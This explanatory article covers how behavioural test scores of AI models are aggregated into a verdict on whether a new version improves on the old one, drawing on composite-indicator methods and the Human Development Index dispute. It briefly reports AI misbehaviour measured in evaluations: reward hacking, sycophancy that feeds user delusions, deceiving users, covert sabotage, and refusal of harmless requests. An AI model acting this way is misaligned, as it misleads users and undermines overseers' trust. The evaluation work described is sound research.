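# Combining behavioural evaluations of a deployed AI model into a judgement of improvement

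## What a behavioural evaluation of a deployed model produces

A behavioural evaluation tests how an AI model tends to act, rather than what it knows or can do. Developers of large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, run many of these tests before they replace one version of a model with the next. They check whether the new version tells the truth, whether it flatters its users, whether it refuses to help with a crime and whether it also refuses harmless requests. When some results improve and others get worse, someone has to combine them into a judgement of whether the new version is better.

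A behavioural category is one kind of conduct that testers score separately, such as honesty or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Teams use different categories. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour for OpenAI, including sexual content and deceiving users about tool use. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) took 28 categories from psychology and the behavioural sciences, including risk aversion, agreeableness and need for power. A model's score profile is the list of its scores on all the categories. The incumbent is the version now in use, and the candidate is the version that may replace it.

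### From a scenario to a score

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) is a tool that automates the whole process. A researcher first describes the behaviour, such as delusional sycophancy, in which the model goes along with a user's delusions and makes them worse instead of bringing the conversation back to reality. A language model then invents scenarios that might provoke the behaviour, such as a user who believes in a telepathic bond with a pet. Another instance plays the user and talks with the model under test for five turns. Finally, an LLM judge, a language model that scores transcripts against written criteria (a rubric), marks the conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared. After 100 conversations, the software averages the marks or calculates the share that are 7 or higher.

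People can do the judge's work, though more slowly, and they can also provide the standard against which models are compared. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned statements from psychological questionnaires into concrete situations to compare models' dispositions with people's.

A test has sampling error because it contains a limited number of scenarios, and a different set would have given a somewhat different result. If an unwanted behaviour appears in 20 of 100 independent conversations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 28%. A candidate that scores 15% on a test of this size may be no better than an incumbent that scores 20%.

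Judge error arises in the marking, and adding scenarios does not remove it if the judge makes the same mistake on all of them. Gupta and colleagues marked 40 transcripts by hand and found a rank correlation of 0.86 between their marks and those of Claude Opus 4.1, the best judge they tried (a value of 1 would mean that both ranked the transcripts in the same order). They had refined the judge's instructions partly in response to that model's mistakes, so the figure may be somewhat too high.

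Scores also depend on the rest of the evaluation setup, including which model plays the user. In one experiment, the tested model had secret instructions to grow more cheerful as a conversation went on. It scored about 6 points above an ordinary model when Claude Opus 4.1 played the user, but only about 1 point above when GPT-5 did. The ranking of models can change too. When the testing model's amount of reasoning was varied, the rankings of four Claude models for self-preference (favouring their own work when acting as a neutral judge) agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's W of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased. There is also evidence that such scores reflect real differences in behaviour. The tool separated specially instructed models from ordinary ones for nine of ten planted quirks, and in the remaining case, self-promotion, the ordinary model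 turned out to promote itself just as much.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Researchers call a tendency of this kind a propensity and contrast it with a capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) defines a capability evaluation as one that concerns what a system can and cannot do. A model that can write a convincing fraudulent email but declines nearly every request for one has a high capability and a low propensity for writing such emails.

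The two also call for different mathematics. Item response theory, a statistical theory of tests, commonly describes success on a task by the formula

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the ability of whoever takes the test, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped function that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, object that a model can have too much of a propensity as well as too little. They therefore give each task a lower limit L and an upper limit U:

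P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − L)) · σ(a(U − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the propensity, and A rescales the curve so that success is certain in the middle of the band. Near either limit of the band, the chance of success is about one half. As U goes to infinity, the last factor approaches 1 and the formula reduces to the one for capabilities.

One example offers a choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars, and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. The expected values are 10, 15 and 5 dollars. A reckless model picks the 500-dollar gamble and a timid one picks the certain 10 dollars, but both options have a lower expected value than the 30-dollar gamble. Whether a more risk-averse model is better or worse therefore depends on the task.

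Refusal works the same way, since a model can refuse too little or too much. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on its tests of the model at release, therefore gives two rates, one for safe handling of harmful requests and one for helpfulness on legitimate ones. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on safety but be useless.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also object to the common practice of using a single summary score, because it depends on the mixture of situations in the test and can confuse unwillingness with inability. In the sabotage test that comes with Bloom, for example, the testers order the model to sabotage a task in secret to find out whether it can. A low score might mean that the model was unwilling to sabotage the task or that it tried and failed.

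Developers also run safety and capability tests under different conditions. For an August update of GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which account for most usage, and its capability tests at maximum effort to obtain an upper bound. Scores from one setting may not hold at another. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, showed less self-preference when Gupta and colleagues let it reason for longer.

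### Pass rates, means and frequencies

A pass rate, one of three common forms of score, is the share of test conversations in which the model behaved acceptably. OpenAI reports, for example, that robustness to indirect prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in web pages or other outside material) rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. That is a gain of 3.56 percentage points, but it also means that failures fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. The improvement therefore looks much larger as a ratio of failure rates than as a difference in pass rates.

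A mean score, often on a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, reflects how strongly a model shows a behaviour. It can rank models differently from a rate computed from the same scores. Suppose the judge gives model A a 5 for sycophancy in all of ten conversations, and gives model B a 1 in eight of them and a 9 in the other two. Model A has the worse mean, 5 against 2.6. But if the testers count only scores of 7 or more, model A has a rate of zero and model B a rate of 20%. Which model someone prefers will depend on whether they are more concerned about mild flattery in every conversation or severe flattery in a few.

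The third form is a frequency in real use, usually per 100,000 responses or turns (a turn is one user message with the model's reply). Williams and colleagues measured "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, which means satisfying a training signal without doing the intended task. They found it in 35.2 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.4, or about one in 2,800. A random sample of 1,000 turns would contain no cases about 70% of the time. Rates also differ widely between kinds of misbehaviour. In a related study on its alignment blog, OpenAI worked with categories whose rates spanned four orders of magnitude.

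Bad conduct is rare in ordinary traffic, so testers deliberately collect difficult cases. OpenAI builds its main safety benchmarks around conversations that its existing models handled poorly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A pass rate of 90% on such a set therefore does not mean that one in ten real conversations goes wrong.

### A mixed profile

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows what a developer may have after a behavioural evaluation. It compares the candidate model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 5.

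| Category | Claude Opus 5.5 against Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests in a single message | Slightly worse, mainly on illegal substances |
| Long conversations about biological weapons | Better |
| Long conversations about tracking and surveillance | Worse |
| Long conversations about influence operations | Worse |
| Child safety and mental health | Comparable |
| Election integrity | Slightly worse, within the margin of error |
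| Even-handedness on political prompts | Slightly better |
| Resistance to prompt injection | Similar or better |

In computer security work, the new model had the highest rate of helping with benign and dual-use tasks and the lowest rate of refusing malicious requests of the models compared. Anthropic described the results on harmlessness, user wellbeing and bias as "broadly comparable" to those of Opus 5. A reader could accept every row of the table and still disagree with that summary, for instance because they care more about surveillance than about political balance. Any rule for combining the rows involves a judgement about such priorities, whether or not it uses explicit weights.

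### Four questions for one number

People use a combined number to answer at least four questions:

1. Which of several models ranks higher?
2. Does the model meet a standard?
3. Is the candidate better than the incumbent?
4. Does releasing the candidate raise or lower the risk of harm?

Even an evaluation that covers one category of behaviour and measures it perfectly can support different judgements of a model. Suppose that an incumbent deceives users in 40 of every 100,000 responses, the candidate in 30 and a competitor's model in 20, and that the developer has set a limit of 35. The candidate ranks below the competitor's model, meets the limit and improves on the incumbent. If the candidate is also more capable and attracts twice the traffic, users will encounter 60 deceptions in the time they used to encounter 40, so the expected harm rises unless the new deceptions are milder.

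To rank models, testers need only their relative order, but to judge a model against a standard they need an absolute level and a threshold. The right threshold depends on the use, because an error rate that is tolerable in an entertainment recommender may be unacceptable in a hospital. To compare a candidate model with the incumbent, testers have to run both through the same scenarios with the same judge. An estimate of risk must also account for how many people use the system, what it has permission to do, how bad each failure would be and which safeguards are in place.

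Developers answer some of these questions separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 presents the model as an upgrade to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and rates its alignment risk as "very low", though higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. On Anthropic's automated audit of misaligned behaviour, Claude Mythos 5.1 improved on its predecessor, Mythos 5, but did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5.

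Outsiders often find it hard to work out how test results become a risk level. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of a later Anthropic system card, Mowshowitz complains that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel, without saying what higher number would have crossed its threshold for biological weapons. He adds that most of these decisions turn out well.

### How a deployed system differs from a fixed benchmark

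A fixed benchmark, such as a mathematics examination with an answer key, uses the same test items and scoring method for every model. Behavioural tests are often not fixed in this way. Bloom generates new scenarios on each run unless the researcher fixes them in advance, and OpenAI cautions that scores from its older system cards are generally not comparable with new ones because its policies, graders and datasets change.

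Even a fixed set of test items can favour a new model over earlier ones. OpenAI's set of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, consists of attacks designed to defeat the company's earlier models. Those models do badly on it, as OpenAI says is expected. A new model with just as many weaknesses, but different ones, would look like an improvement.

Evaluations also differ in what they test. OpenAI runs its main safety benchmarks on the model without safeguards, whereas users interact with the model together with filters, monitors and standing instructions. An improvement measured without safeguards may therefore be larger or smaller than the improvement users experience.

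Better test design could reduce these problems. Four further differences concern the deployed system itself, and each is a claim that needs evidence:

- Its inputs change. People bring different conversations to it over time, and a new version may itself alter what they ask for, so a score on old conversations may misjudge conduct in new ones.
- People depend on it. Users have fitted their work and habits to the incumbent, and a replacement may cost them something even if every score rises.
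- The alternative is a specific incumbent. What matters is the effect of putting this version in the place of that one, and a position on a general scale may be a poor guide to it.
- The verdict leads to an action. The developer releases the candidate, restricts it or holds it back, and a wrong release may cost far more, or far less, than a wrong delay.

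## Formulas for combining category scores, and what their weights mean

An aggregation rule turns score profiles into one number, one ranking or one verdict. Statisticians have long used such rules to compare countries, merging measurements such as income and life expectancy into a single figure called a composite indicator. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers the main formulas and their assumptions. Much of its advice also applies to language models.

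The rules are easiest to compare on one invented example. A developer tests an incumbent model and a candidate model on five categories. Each score is a pass rate in per cent, so a higher score is better.

| Category | Incumbent | Candidate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 80 | 90 | +10 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 96 | 97 | +1 |
| Answering harmless requests | 70 | 88 | +18 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 85 | 65 | −20 |
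| Privacy | 90 | 90 | 0 |

### Rules that let gains make up for losses

The most common rule is the weighted arithmetic mean,

A = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where x₁ to xₙ are the category scores and w₁ to wₙ are their weights, which add up to 1. With five equal weights of 0.2, the incumbent scores 84.2 and the candidate 86.0. The candidate gains 29 points across three categories and loses 20 on sycophancy, so it comes out ahead. Compensation is the property of a rule by which a gain in one category can make up for a loss in another. In an arithmetic mean, only the top of the scale limits it.

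The formula assumes that the rate at which one category trades off against another does not depend on the scores in the other categories. Decision theorists call this preferential independence, and the OECD considers it a very strong condition. The OECD's counterexample is that sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and ozone together harm plants more than the sum of their separate effects. Different kinds of bad conduct in a model may interact similarly. A model that goes along with a user's false belief probably does more damage if it also invents evidence for that belief.

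The geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them:

G = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ.

With equal weights, the geometric mean is 83.7 for the incumbent and 85.2 for the candidate. Equal proportional changes have equal effects on it, so a rise from 40 to 44 counts the same as a rise from 80 to 88, and an extra point raises the composite most in the weakest category. The OECD compares two imaginary countries, one with scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1 and the other with four scores of 6. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. Raising one score from 1 to 2 increases the first country's composite by 19%, while an extra point in one category increases the second country's by only 4%.

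In the five-category example the two means hardly differ, because all the scores lie between 65 and 97. Imbalance lowers the geometric mean sharply only when some score is close to zero, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero.

The result also depends on whether the developer multiplies pass rates or failure rates. The incumbent's failure rates are 20, 4, 30, 15 and 10, with a geometric mean of 12.9. The candidate's are 10, 3, 12, 35 and 10, with a geometric mean of 10.5. A lower total is better when the formula uses failure rates, so it rewards imbalance. A model with no failures in one category would get a perfect total of zero however badly it behaved in the other four.

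Both means belong to a larger family, which Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, uses to discuss how far one good should be able to replace another. With general weights it reads

M = (w₁x₁^r + w₂x₂^r + … + wₙxₙ^r)^(1/r).

At r = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As r approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as r falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score in the profile. In the example, with equal weights, the candidate stays ahead until r falls to about −3.3. The incumbent therefore scores higher under this family only if the developer penalises imbalance much more than the geometric mean does.

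The Mazziotta–Pareto index starts from the arithmetic mean and subtracts a penalty for imbalance:

I = M − S²/M,

where M is the mean of a model's category scores and S is their standard deviation. (Its co-inventor is the statistician Adriano Pareto, not the economist Vilfredo Pareto, after whom Pareto improvements are named.) Applied directly to the example, the formula takes 0.9 points from the incumbent and 1.4 from the candidate, which leaves 83.3 and 84.6. It assumes that unevenness is bad in itself, even when it comes from unusually good conduct in one category. A profile of 95, 30, 30, 30 and 30 scores 27.3. If the 95 rises to 100 and nothing else changes, the index falls to 26.2. Such cases hardly arise on the scale that the index normally uses, which centres each category on 100 with a standard deviation of 10, but they can arise with raw percentages.

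### Rules that restrict compensation

A developer who thinks that a system is only as good as its worst conduct can use the minimum, min(x₁, …, xₙ). It falls from 70 for the incumbent to 65 for the candidate, so the incumbent wins regardless of the candidate's gains in other categories. Using the minimum assumes that levels are comparable across categories, so that 65 on sycophancy is worse than 70 on harmless requests. It also ignores every score except the lowest, so a model with 65 in all five categories would tie with the candidate.

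As a compromise, a developer can set a floor tᵢ for each category, fail any model with a score xᵢ below its floor, and compare the models that pass by their means. With all floors at 60, both versions pass and the candidate wins on its higher mean. With floors at 70, the incumbent just passes and the candidate fails. With floors at 75, both fail, and the developer still has to decide which to keep running.

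Under this rule, a tiny difference at the floor matters more than a large one above it. But sampling error can make it unclear which side of the floor a model is on. If the candidate's 65% comes from 100 independent conversations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 74%, so its true rate could well be above a floor of 70%. In controlled experiments with guardrail metrics, experimenters handle this by deciding in advance how much loss to tolerate and how certain they need to be.

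In lexicographic order, the developer ranks the categories by priority, compares the models on the first one, and goes on to the next only if the models tie. If refusal of harmful requests comes first, the candidate wins by 97 to 96, and its 20-point loss on sycophancy doesn't count. If sycophancy comes first, the incumbent wins. A developer who uses this order assumes that no gain in a lower category, however large, can justify any loss in a higher one.

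Exact ties are rare in measured scores, so the lower categories would hardly ever count. Treating small differences as ties would let them count more often, but it can make the ranking circular. Suppose that differences of less than 3 points count as ties, and that versions A, B and C score 90, 92 and 94 in the first category and 80, 70 and 60 in the second. A ties with B on the first category and B ties with C, so A beats B and B beats C on the second. But C beats A on the first category, by 4 points.

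Pareto comparison needs no weights or priorities. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one category better and none worse. The candidate is better in three categories, equal in one and worse in one, so neither version is a Pareto improvement on the other. This is the usual outcome when there are many categories. If each of 20 scores were as likely to rise as to fall, independently of the others, only about one candidate in a million would improve on all of them. Real scores often move together, which makes a Pareto improvement more likely.

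| Rule | Incumbent | Candidate | Preferred version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 84.2 | 86.0 | Candidate |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 83.7 | 85.2 | Candidate |
| Mean with a penalty for imbalance | 83.3 | 84.6 | Candidate |
| Minimum | 70 | 65 | Incumbent |
| Floors of 70, then the mean | 84.2 | Fails | Incumbent |
| Lexicographic, harmful requests first | 96 | 97 | Candidate |
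| Lexicographic, sycophancy first | 85 | 65 | Incumbent |
| Pareto comparison | No single score | No single score | Neither |

### Weights in a sum are exchange rates

In a weighted arithmetic mean, the ratio of two weights sets how many points in one category make up for a point lost in the other. If sycophancy has the weight w₄ and honesty the weight w₁, a model that loses one point on sycophancy must gain w₄/w₁ points on honesty to keep the same total. This is a narrower meaning than importance, which is what people tend to think a weight measures.

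Equal weights make a point in one category worth a point in any other. The candidate loses 20 points on sycophancy and gains 29 in total across the other four categories, so it wins as long as a point of sycophancy is worth less than 29/20, or 1.45, points elsewhere. If the other four categories keep equal weights, the incumbent wins once sycophancy has more than about 27% of the total weight. A committee would therefore release the candidate if it chose 25% and keep the incumbent if it chose 30%, and it would probably struggle to justify one figure over the other.

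A statement such as "honesty matters twice as much as privacy" does not determine how many privacy points should offset one honesty point, because that number depends on how each category is scored. If the developer starts scoring privacy out of 1,000 instead of 100, its weight must be divided by ten to keep the total the same, even though nobody's view of privacy has changed. The OECD describes this as an inconsistency between how people think of weights and how weights work in the formula. It recommends rules without compensation when weights are meant to express importance. Some voting rules are of this kind, because they count the categories that favour each model and ignore the size of the difference.

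In a geometric mean the weights also set exchange rates, but the rates vary with the scores. Under equal weights, one point on sycophancy is worth 70/85, or 0.82, points on answering harmless requests at the incumbent's scores, and 88/65, or 1.35, at the candidate's. The incumbent has the higher geometric mean once the weight on sycophancy exceeds about 25%.

### Normalisation is hidden weighting

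Pass rates, mean marks and frequencies come in different units, so normalisation puts them on a common scale. A popular method is to divide each score by its standard deviation across models, usually after subtracting the average.

Suppose the spreads are 10 points for honesty, 2 for refusing harmful requests, 20 for answering harmless ones, 5 for resisting sycophancy and 8 for privacy. Dividing the candidate's changes by these spreads gives +1, +0.5, +0.9, −4 and 0. Their mean is −0.32, so the incumbent wins.

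The developer could truthfully describe both this calculation and the original one as using equal weights. But dividing by the spreads has the same effect as giving the raw scores these weights:

| Category | Spread between models | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 10 | 10% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2 | 51% |
| Answering harmless requests | 20 | 5% |
| Resisting sycophancy | 5 | 21% |
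| Privacy | 8 | 13% |

The weight on sycophancy is still close to its original 20%. The incumbent wins mainly because the category with the candidate's largest gain now has a weight of only 5%. The ranking under the Mazziotta–Pareto index also reverses. On a scale where the incumbent scores 100 in every category and one spread equals 10 points, the candidate scores 110, 105, 109, 60 and 100. Its mean is 96.8, which the penalty for imbalance lowers to 93.2.

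Dividing by the spread is reasonable because if models rarely differ by more than a few points on sycophancy, a fall of 20 points is extraordinary and deserves attention. But how unusual a change is doesn't show how much harm it does, since a small spread may only mean that all models behave well and that the remaining differences have little practical effect.

The spread also depends on which models the developer includes. If adding an old, very sycophantic model raises the spread on sycophancy from 5 to 10 and leaves the other spreads the same, the mean change becomes +0.08 and the candidate wins again, even though neither the candidate nor the incumbent has changed. Converting scores to ranks instead discards the distances between models, and rescaling each category to run from its lowest observed value to its highest lets one outlier set the scale.

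Leaving the scores as they are does not avoid the problem, because their units are also a choice. For example, OpenAI's eighteenfold cut in prompt injection failures would add only 0.7 points to a mean of five pass rates.

An OECD example builds an index from temperature and humidity in two imaginary countries by dividing each measurement by the leading country's value and taking the mean. With temperature in Celsius, one country's index rises from 0.94872 in 2003 to 0.94875 in 2004. With the same temperatures in Fahrenheit, it falls from 0.9648 to 0.9645. The changes are tiny, but their direction should not depend on the unit. It does because zero degrees is a different temperature on each scale, so the ratio between two temperatures also differs.

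### What kind of scale the scores are on

In the 1940s the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurements into four types, according to how freely someone can relabel them without losing information:

- On a nominal scale the numbers are only names, such as codes for languages, and any one-to-one relabelling will do.
- An ordinal scale fixes the order but not the distances, as with finishing places in a race.
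- On an interval scale differences are meaningful but the zero is arbitrary, as with Celsius.
- A ratio scale also has a natural zero, so only the unit is free, as with length.

*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains the principle Stevens drew from this, that researchers should use only statistics that are invariant to a change from one legitimate set of numbers to another. The mean of a judge's marks can violate this principle. Suppose an LLM judge marks two conversations from each of two models on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is best. Model A receives 3 and 3, and model B receives 2 and 5. The means are 3 and 3.5, so B is better by this measure.

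If the rubric's marks only rank the five levels from worst to best, then 1, 2, 4, 4.5 and 5 are equally legitimate labels for them. Model A now has 4 and 4, while model B still has 2 and 5, so A is better, with a mean of 4 against 3.5. The judge's opinion of every conversation is unchanged, but the new labels make the step from the second level to the third larger than the steps above it. That would be sensible if the second level stood for flattery that misleads the user and the third for flattery that is only tiresome.

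Developers can check whether relabelling the levels could reverse a result by comparing, for each level, the share of each model's conversations that reached it or went higher. If one model's share is at least as large at every level, no relabelling that keeps the order can rank it below the other. Here, 100% of model A's conversations reached the third level or higher, against 50% of model B's, but 50% of model B's reached the fifth level and none of model A's did, so which model ranks higher depends on the labels.

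Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who rely on Stevens's types to choose methods overlook the classical criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Averaging a judge's marks can be reasonable in practice, particularly if the result holds when the levels are given other plausible numbers. But a developer who averages them assumes something about the distances between the levels.

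Pareto comparison and lexicographic order require only the order of the models within each category. Taking the minimum requires a common scale for comparing levels across categories. A weighted arithmetic mean requires meaningful differences between scores, but moving a category's zero point changes both models' means by the same amount and so doesn't affect their order.

With the geometric mean, changing the unit doesn't affect the order of the models, but moving the zero can reverse it. Suppose that even a model that flatters at every opportunity passes 20% of the sycophancy test, because some conversations give it no opening. The developer might then subtract 20 from both sycophancy scores, turning 85 and 65 into 65 and 45. The geometric means become 79.3 for the incumbent and 79.2 for the candidate, so the incumbent ranks higher.

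### The dispute over the Human Development Index

The best-known dispute over an aggregation rule is about the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. The index combines life expectancy, education and income, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The UNDP used the arithmetic mean of the three until 2010, when it switched to the geometric mean.

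Klugman and Kovacevic (2011), in *Measuring Wellbeing*, explain the change on behalf of the office that produces the index. Under the old formula, a dimension's priority did not depend on how low a country scored in it. They thought a high score in one dimension should partly compensate for a low score in another, since money can help a disabled person communicate, but that access to education means little to someone who is starving. They also valued that, under the new formula, changing a component's unit does not change the ranking. They acknowledged the drawback that a country at the lower limit on one component receives an HDI of zero, so they interpreted the lower limits as the least on which a society could survive, which they put at a life expectancy of 20 years and an annual income of 163 dollars per person.

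Martin Ravallion, who then directed development research at the World Bank, worked out the exchange rates. Ravallion (2010), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, objected that a poor country whose health system collapsed could see its HDI rise with only a little economic growth. The rates follow from the formula. For a country with income per person Y and life expectancy L, the extra income that makes up for the loss of a year of life is approximately

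Y × ln(Y/163) / (L − 20).

The logarithm appears because the index uses the logarithm of income. It is close to zero in a country with an average income just above 163 dollars, so the implied value of a year of life there is almost nothing. Ravallion's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011) puts this value at 0.51 dollars for Zimbabwe and about 9,000 dollars for the richest countries. That is a ratio of more than 17,000 to 1, although average incomes differed by a factor of 460. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's average income by 52 cents and shortened lives by a year would have raised the country's score on the index. With an arithmetic mean and the same limits, a year of life would have been worth about 10% of average income in every country. The switch to a geometric mean left the value near that level in rich countries and cut it to less than 0.3% in Zimbabwe.

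In December 2010, Rodríguez, the UNDP's head of research on human development, replied in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (Rodríguez 2010) that the figures were not values of life. In his view, the HDI measures capabilities, the real opportunities that people have to live as they choose, and the huge differences show only that extra income adds very little to capabilities in rich countries. In a longer version of the reply, he defended the new formula using the example of a country that has just suffered an HIV epidemic. He argued that the country should give health more priority than before, which an arithmetic mean does not allow.

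Ravallion's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) points to a tension in this defence. Substitution between components is a matter of exchange rates, so someone who considers the rates irrelevant has no reason to care how much substitution the formula allows. Ravallion agreed that perfect substitution had been a mistake. He objected that the UNDP could have corrected it with a different formula, the economist Satya Chakravarty's generalisation of the old index, without putting such a low value on life in poor countries.

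Ravallion's argument about the exchange rates seems stronger, because the rates determine which changes count as progress, whatever the HDI measures. But there are serious arguments for the UNDP's formula. The economist Sudhir Anand had complained that a year of life should count the same for rich and poor, and Fleurbaey answered that anyone would rather live an extra year in good conditions than in bad ones. Fleurbaey thinks the priority of poor countries belongs in a separate judgement that weighs countries against each other. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible exchange rates but that the HDI produces more sensible rankings. The UNDP has kept the geometric mean, according to its *HDR25 Technical Notes* (2025).

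A developer who uses a geometric mean to protect weak categories can have the same problem as the UNDP. If a model answers only 1% of harmless requests and a new version answers 2%, its score for answering them doubles. With equal weights, that gain offsets a fall in honesty from 80 to 40.

### Where weights can come from

Experts can set the weights through the budget allocation method, in which each expert distributes 100 points among the categories and the developer averages the results. The OECD recommends the method for no more than 10 to 12 indicators, because people lose track beyond that, but OpenAI's study of misbehaviour before release had 20 categories. Experts may also give points to whatever seems urgent. After a scandal about sycophancy, they would probably raise its weight even if sycophantic failures did no more harm than before. Expertise in a subject also does not settle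 how to rank political priorities. For the top level of an index that combines economic, social and environmental goals, the OECD suggests that ordinary voters are the right experts.

Asking experts to compare two categories at a time makes each judgement easier and exposes contradictions, but 20 categories require 190 comparisons. The experts judge how much more important one category is than another. The developer then uses their answers as exchange rates, even though importance is different from how large a gain in one category would offset a loss in another.

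The choice of weighting method can matter a great deal. The OECD calculated a technology index for 23 countries with several sets of weights. University enrolment had a weight of 13% when all eight indicators counted equally and 25% when the weights came from comparing the indicators in pairs. Korea ranked fifth with the equal weights and second with the others.

Users' stated preferences are another source. Researchers can poll users on how concerned they are about privacy or flattery, but the answers again don't give exchange rates. Conjoint analysis, a method from market research, estimates these rates by asking respondents to choose between complete profiles, such as the incumbent's five scores and the candidate's, and fitting a statistical model to many such choices. It requires a large sample, and the results depend on who takes part and how the researchers phrase the options. Researchers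 must also decide whose preferences count. Users who enjoy flattery may give little weight to reducing it, and the victims of a fraud that a model helped to plan may not be users.

Weights based on harm would not depend on anyone's opinion of how important each category is. If a category comes up nᵢ times in 100,000 conversations and each failure does harm hᵢ, then a one-point change in its pass rate changes total harm by nᵢhᵢ/100, so its weight should be proportional to nᵢhᵢ. Suppose that 10,000 conversations give the model an opportunity to flatter the user and each failure does 1 unit of harm, while 100 contain harmful requests and each failure does 500 units. In these two categories, the candidate prevents 500 units of harm by refusing one more harmful request in a hundred, but causes 2,000 units because its pass rate on sycophancy is 20 points lower. If each failure to refuse does 5,000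 units of harm instead, the candidate prevents 5,000 units and causes 2,000, so it reduces total harm.

This is the most principled of the four sources because it connects the weights to what happens to people. But a tenfold change in one severity estimate has just reversed the verdict, and an error of that size is easy to make for rare, serious harms. The calculation also needs pass rates that reflect real traffic, whereas developers often build tests from unusually difficult conversations.

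Equal weights are the usual default because they avoid an argument over weights and are easy to explain. The OECD warns that they may hide a lack of evidence or agreement, and that using them is still a choice of weights. The weight each kind of conduct receives also depends on how the developer divides conduct into categories. Suppose the developer splits sycophancy into flattery and agreement with false beliefs, and the incumbent scores 85 and the candidate 65 on both. The incumbent's mean over six categories is then 84.3 and the candidate's is 82.5, so the split reverses the verdict although neither model has changed.

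Overlap between categories has the same effect, because two tests of much the same conduct give it double weight. But correlation alone does not prove overlap. In an index of electronic business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, yet it was still debatable whether they measured the same thing.

### Disclosing where a rule lies

Since no formula is right for every purpose, some researchers want evaluators at least to declare their choice. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, propose a "pessimism parameter" ρ that shows where a rule lies between the best and the worst score. Their family of rules sorts a model's scores from highest to lowest, x₍₁₎ to x₍ₙ₎, and attaches weights to the positions:

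O = v₁x₍₁₎ + v₂x₍₂₎ + … + vₙx₍ₙ₎.

The parameter is then

ρ = 1 − [(n − 1)v₁ + (n − 2)v₂ + … + vₙ₋₁] / (n − 1).

ρ is 1 when all the weight is on the lowest score (the minimum), 0.5 when the weights are equal (the arithmetic mean), and 0 when all the weight is on the highest score (the maximum). In the five-category example, a blend of the mean and the minimum favours the candidate until ρ reaches about 0.63.

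Gilda and Gilda recommend the minimum as the default for safety-critical evaluations and wherever failure in one category undermines another. For example, a suggestion for committing a crime is unsafe even if it is helpful. Where failures are independent, as with performance in English and in Spanish, they think evaluators can appropriately give credit for strengths. They say evaluators who find the minimum too harsh on a model that excels in nine categories out of ten may choose another value of ρ, as long as they declare it.

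They re-ranked models on two of Stanford's public HELM leaderboards, which mainly test capabilities. On one, which had 54 models and ten tests, none of the five best models by mean score were among the five best by minimum score. On the other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from fifth to twelfth place because it scored 0.28 on a set of difficult mathematics problems. Part of this effect may come from the tests' different scales. One of the low scores on the larger leaderboard is 0.26 for translation, measured by BLEU, which counts overlap with a reference translation. Good translations can differ from the reference in wording, so even an excellent model may score far below 1. Taking the minimum over such tests can therefore rank models on whichever measure tends to give the lowest scores.

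Declaring ρ would reveal a choice that most leaderboards now leave unstated, but readers cannot identify the rule from ρ alone when there are more than two categories. The arithmetic mean and a rule that averages only the highest and lowest scores both have a ρ of 0.5, yet they favour different models. The arithmetic mean gives the incumbent 84.2 and the candidate 86.0, while the other rule gives them 83 and 81. To reproduce the verdict, a reader would need the full set of weights, the normalisation method and the score profiles.

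## What voting theory says about combining categories

A developer can try to avoid exchange rates between categories by using only the order in which each category ranks the models. This is like an election in which the categories are voters and the models are candidates. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) uses this analogy to divide benchmarks into cardinal ones, which average the models' scores, and ordinal ones, which combine only their ranks. Social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions, has produced many results about ordinal rules.

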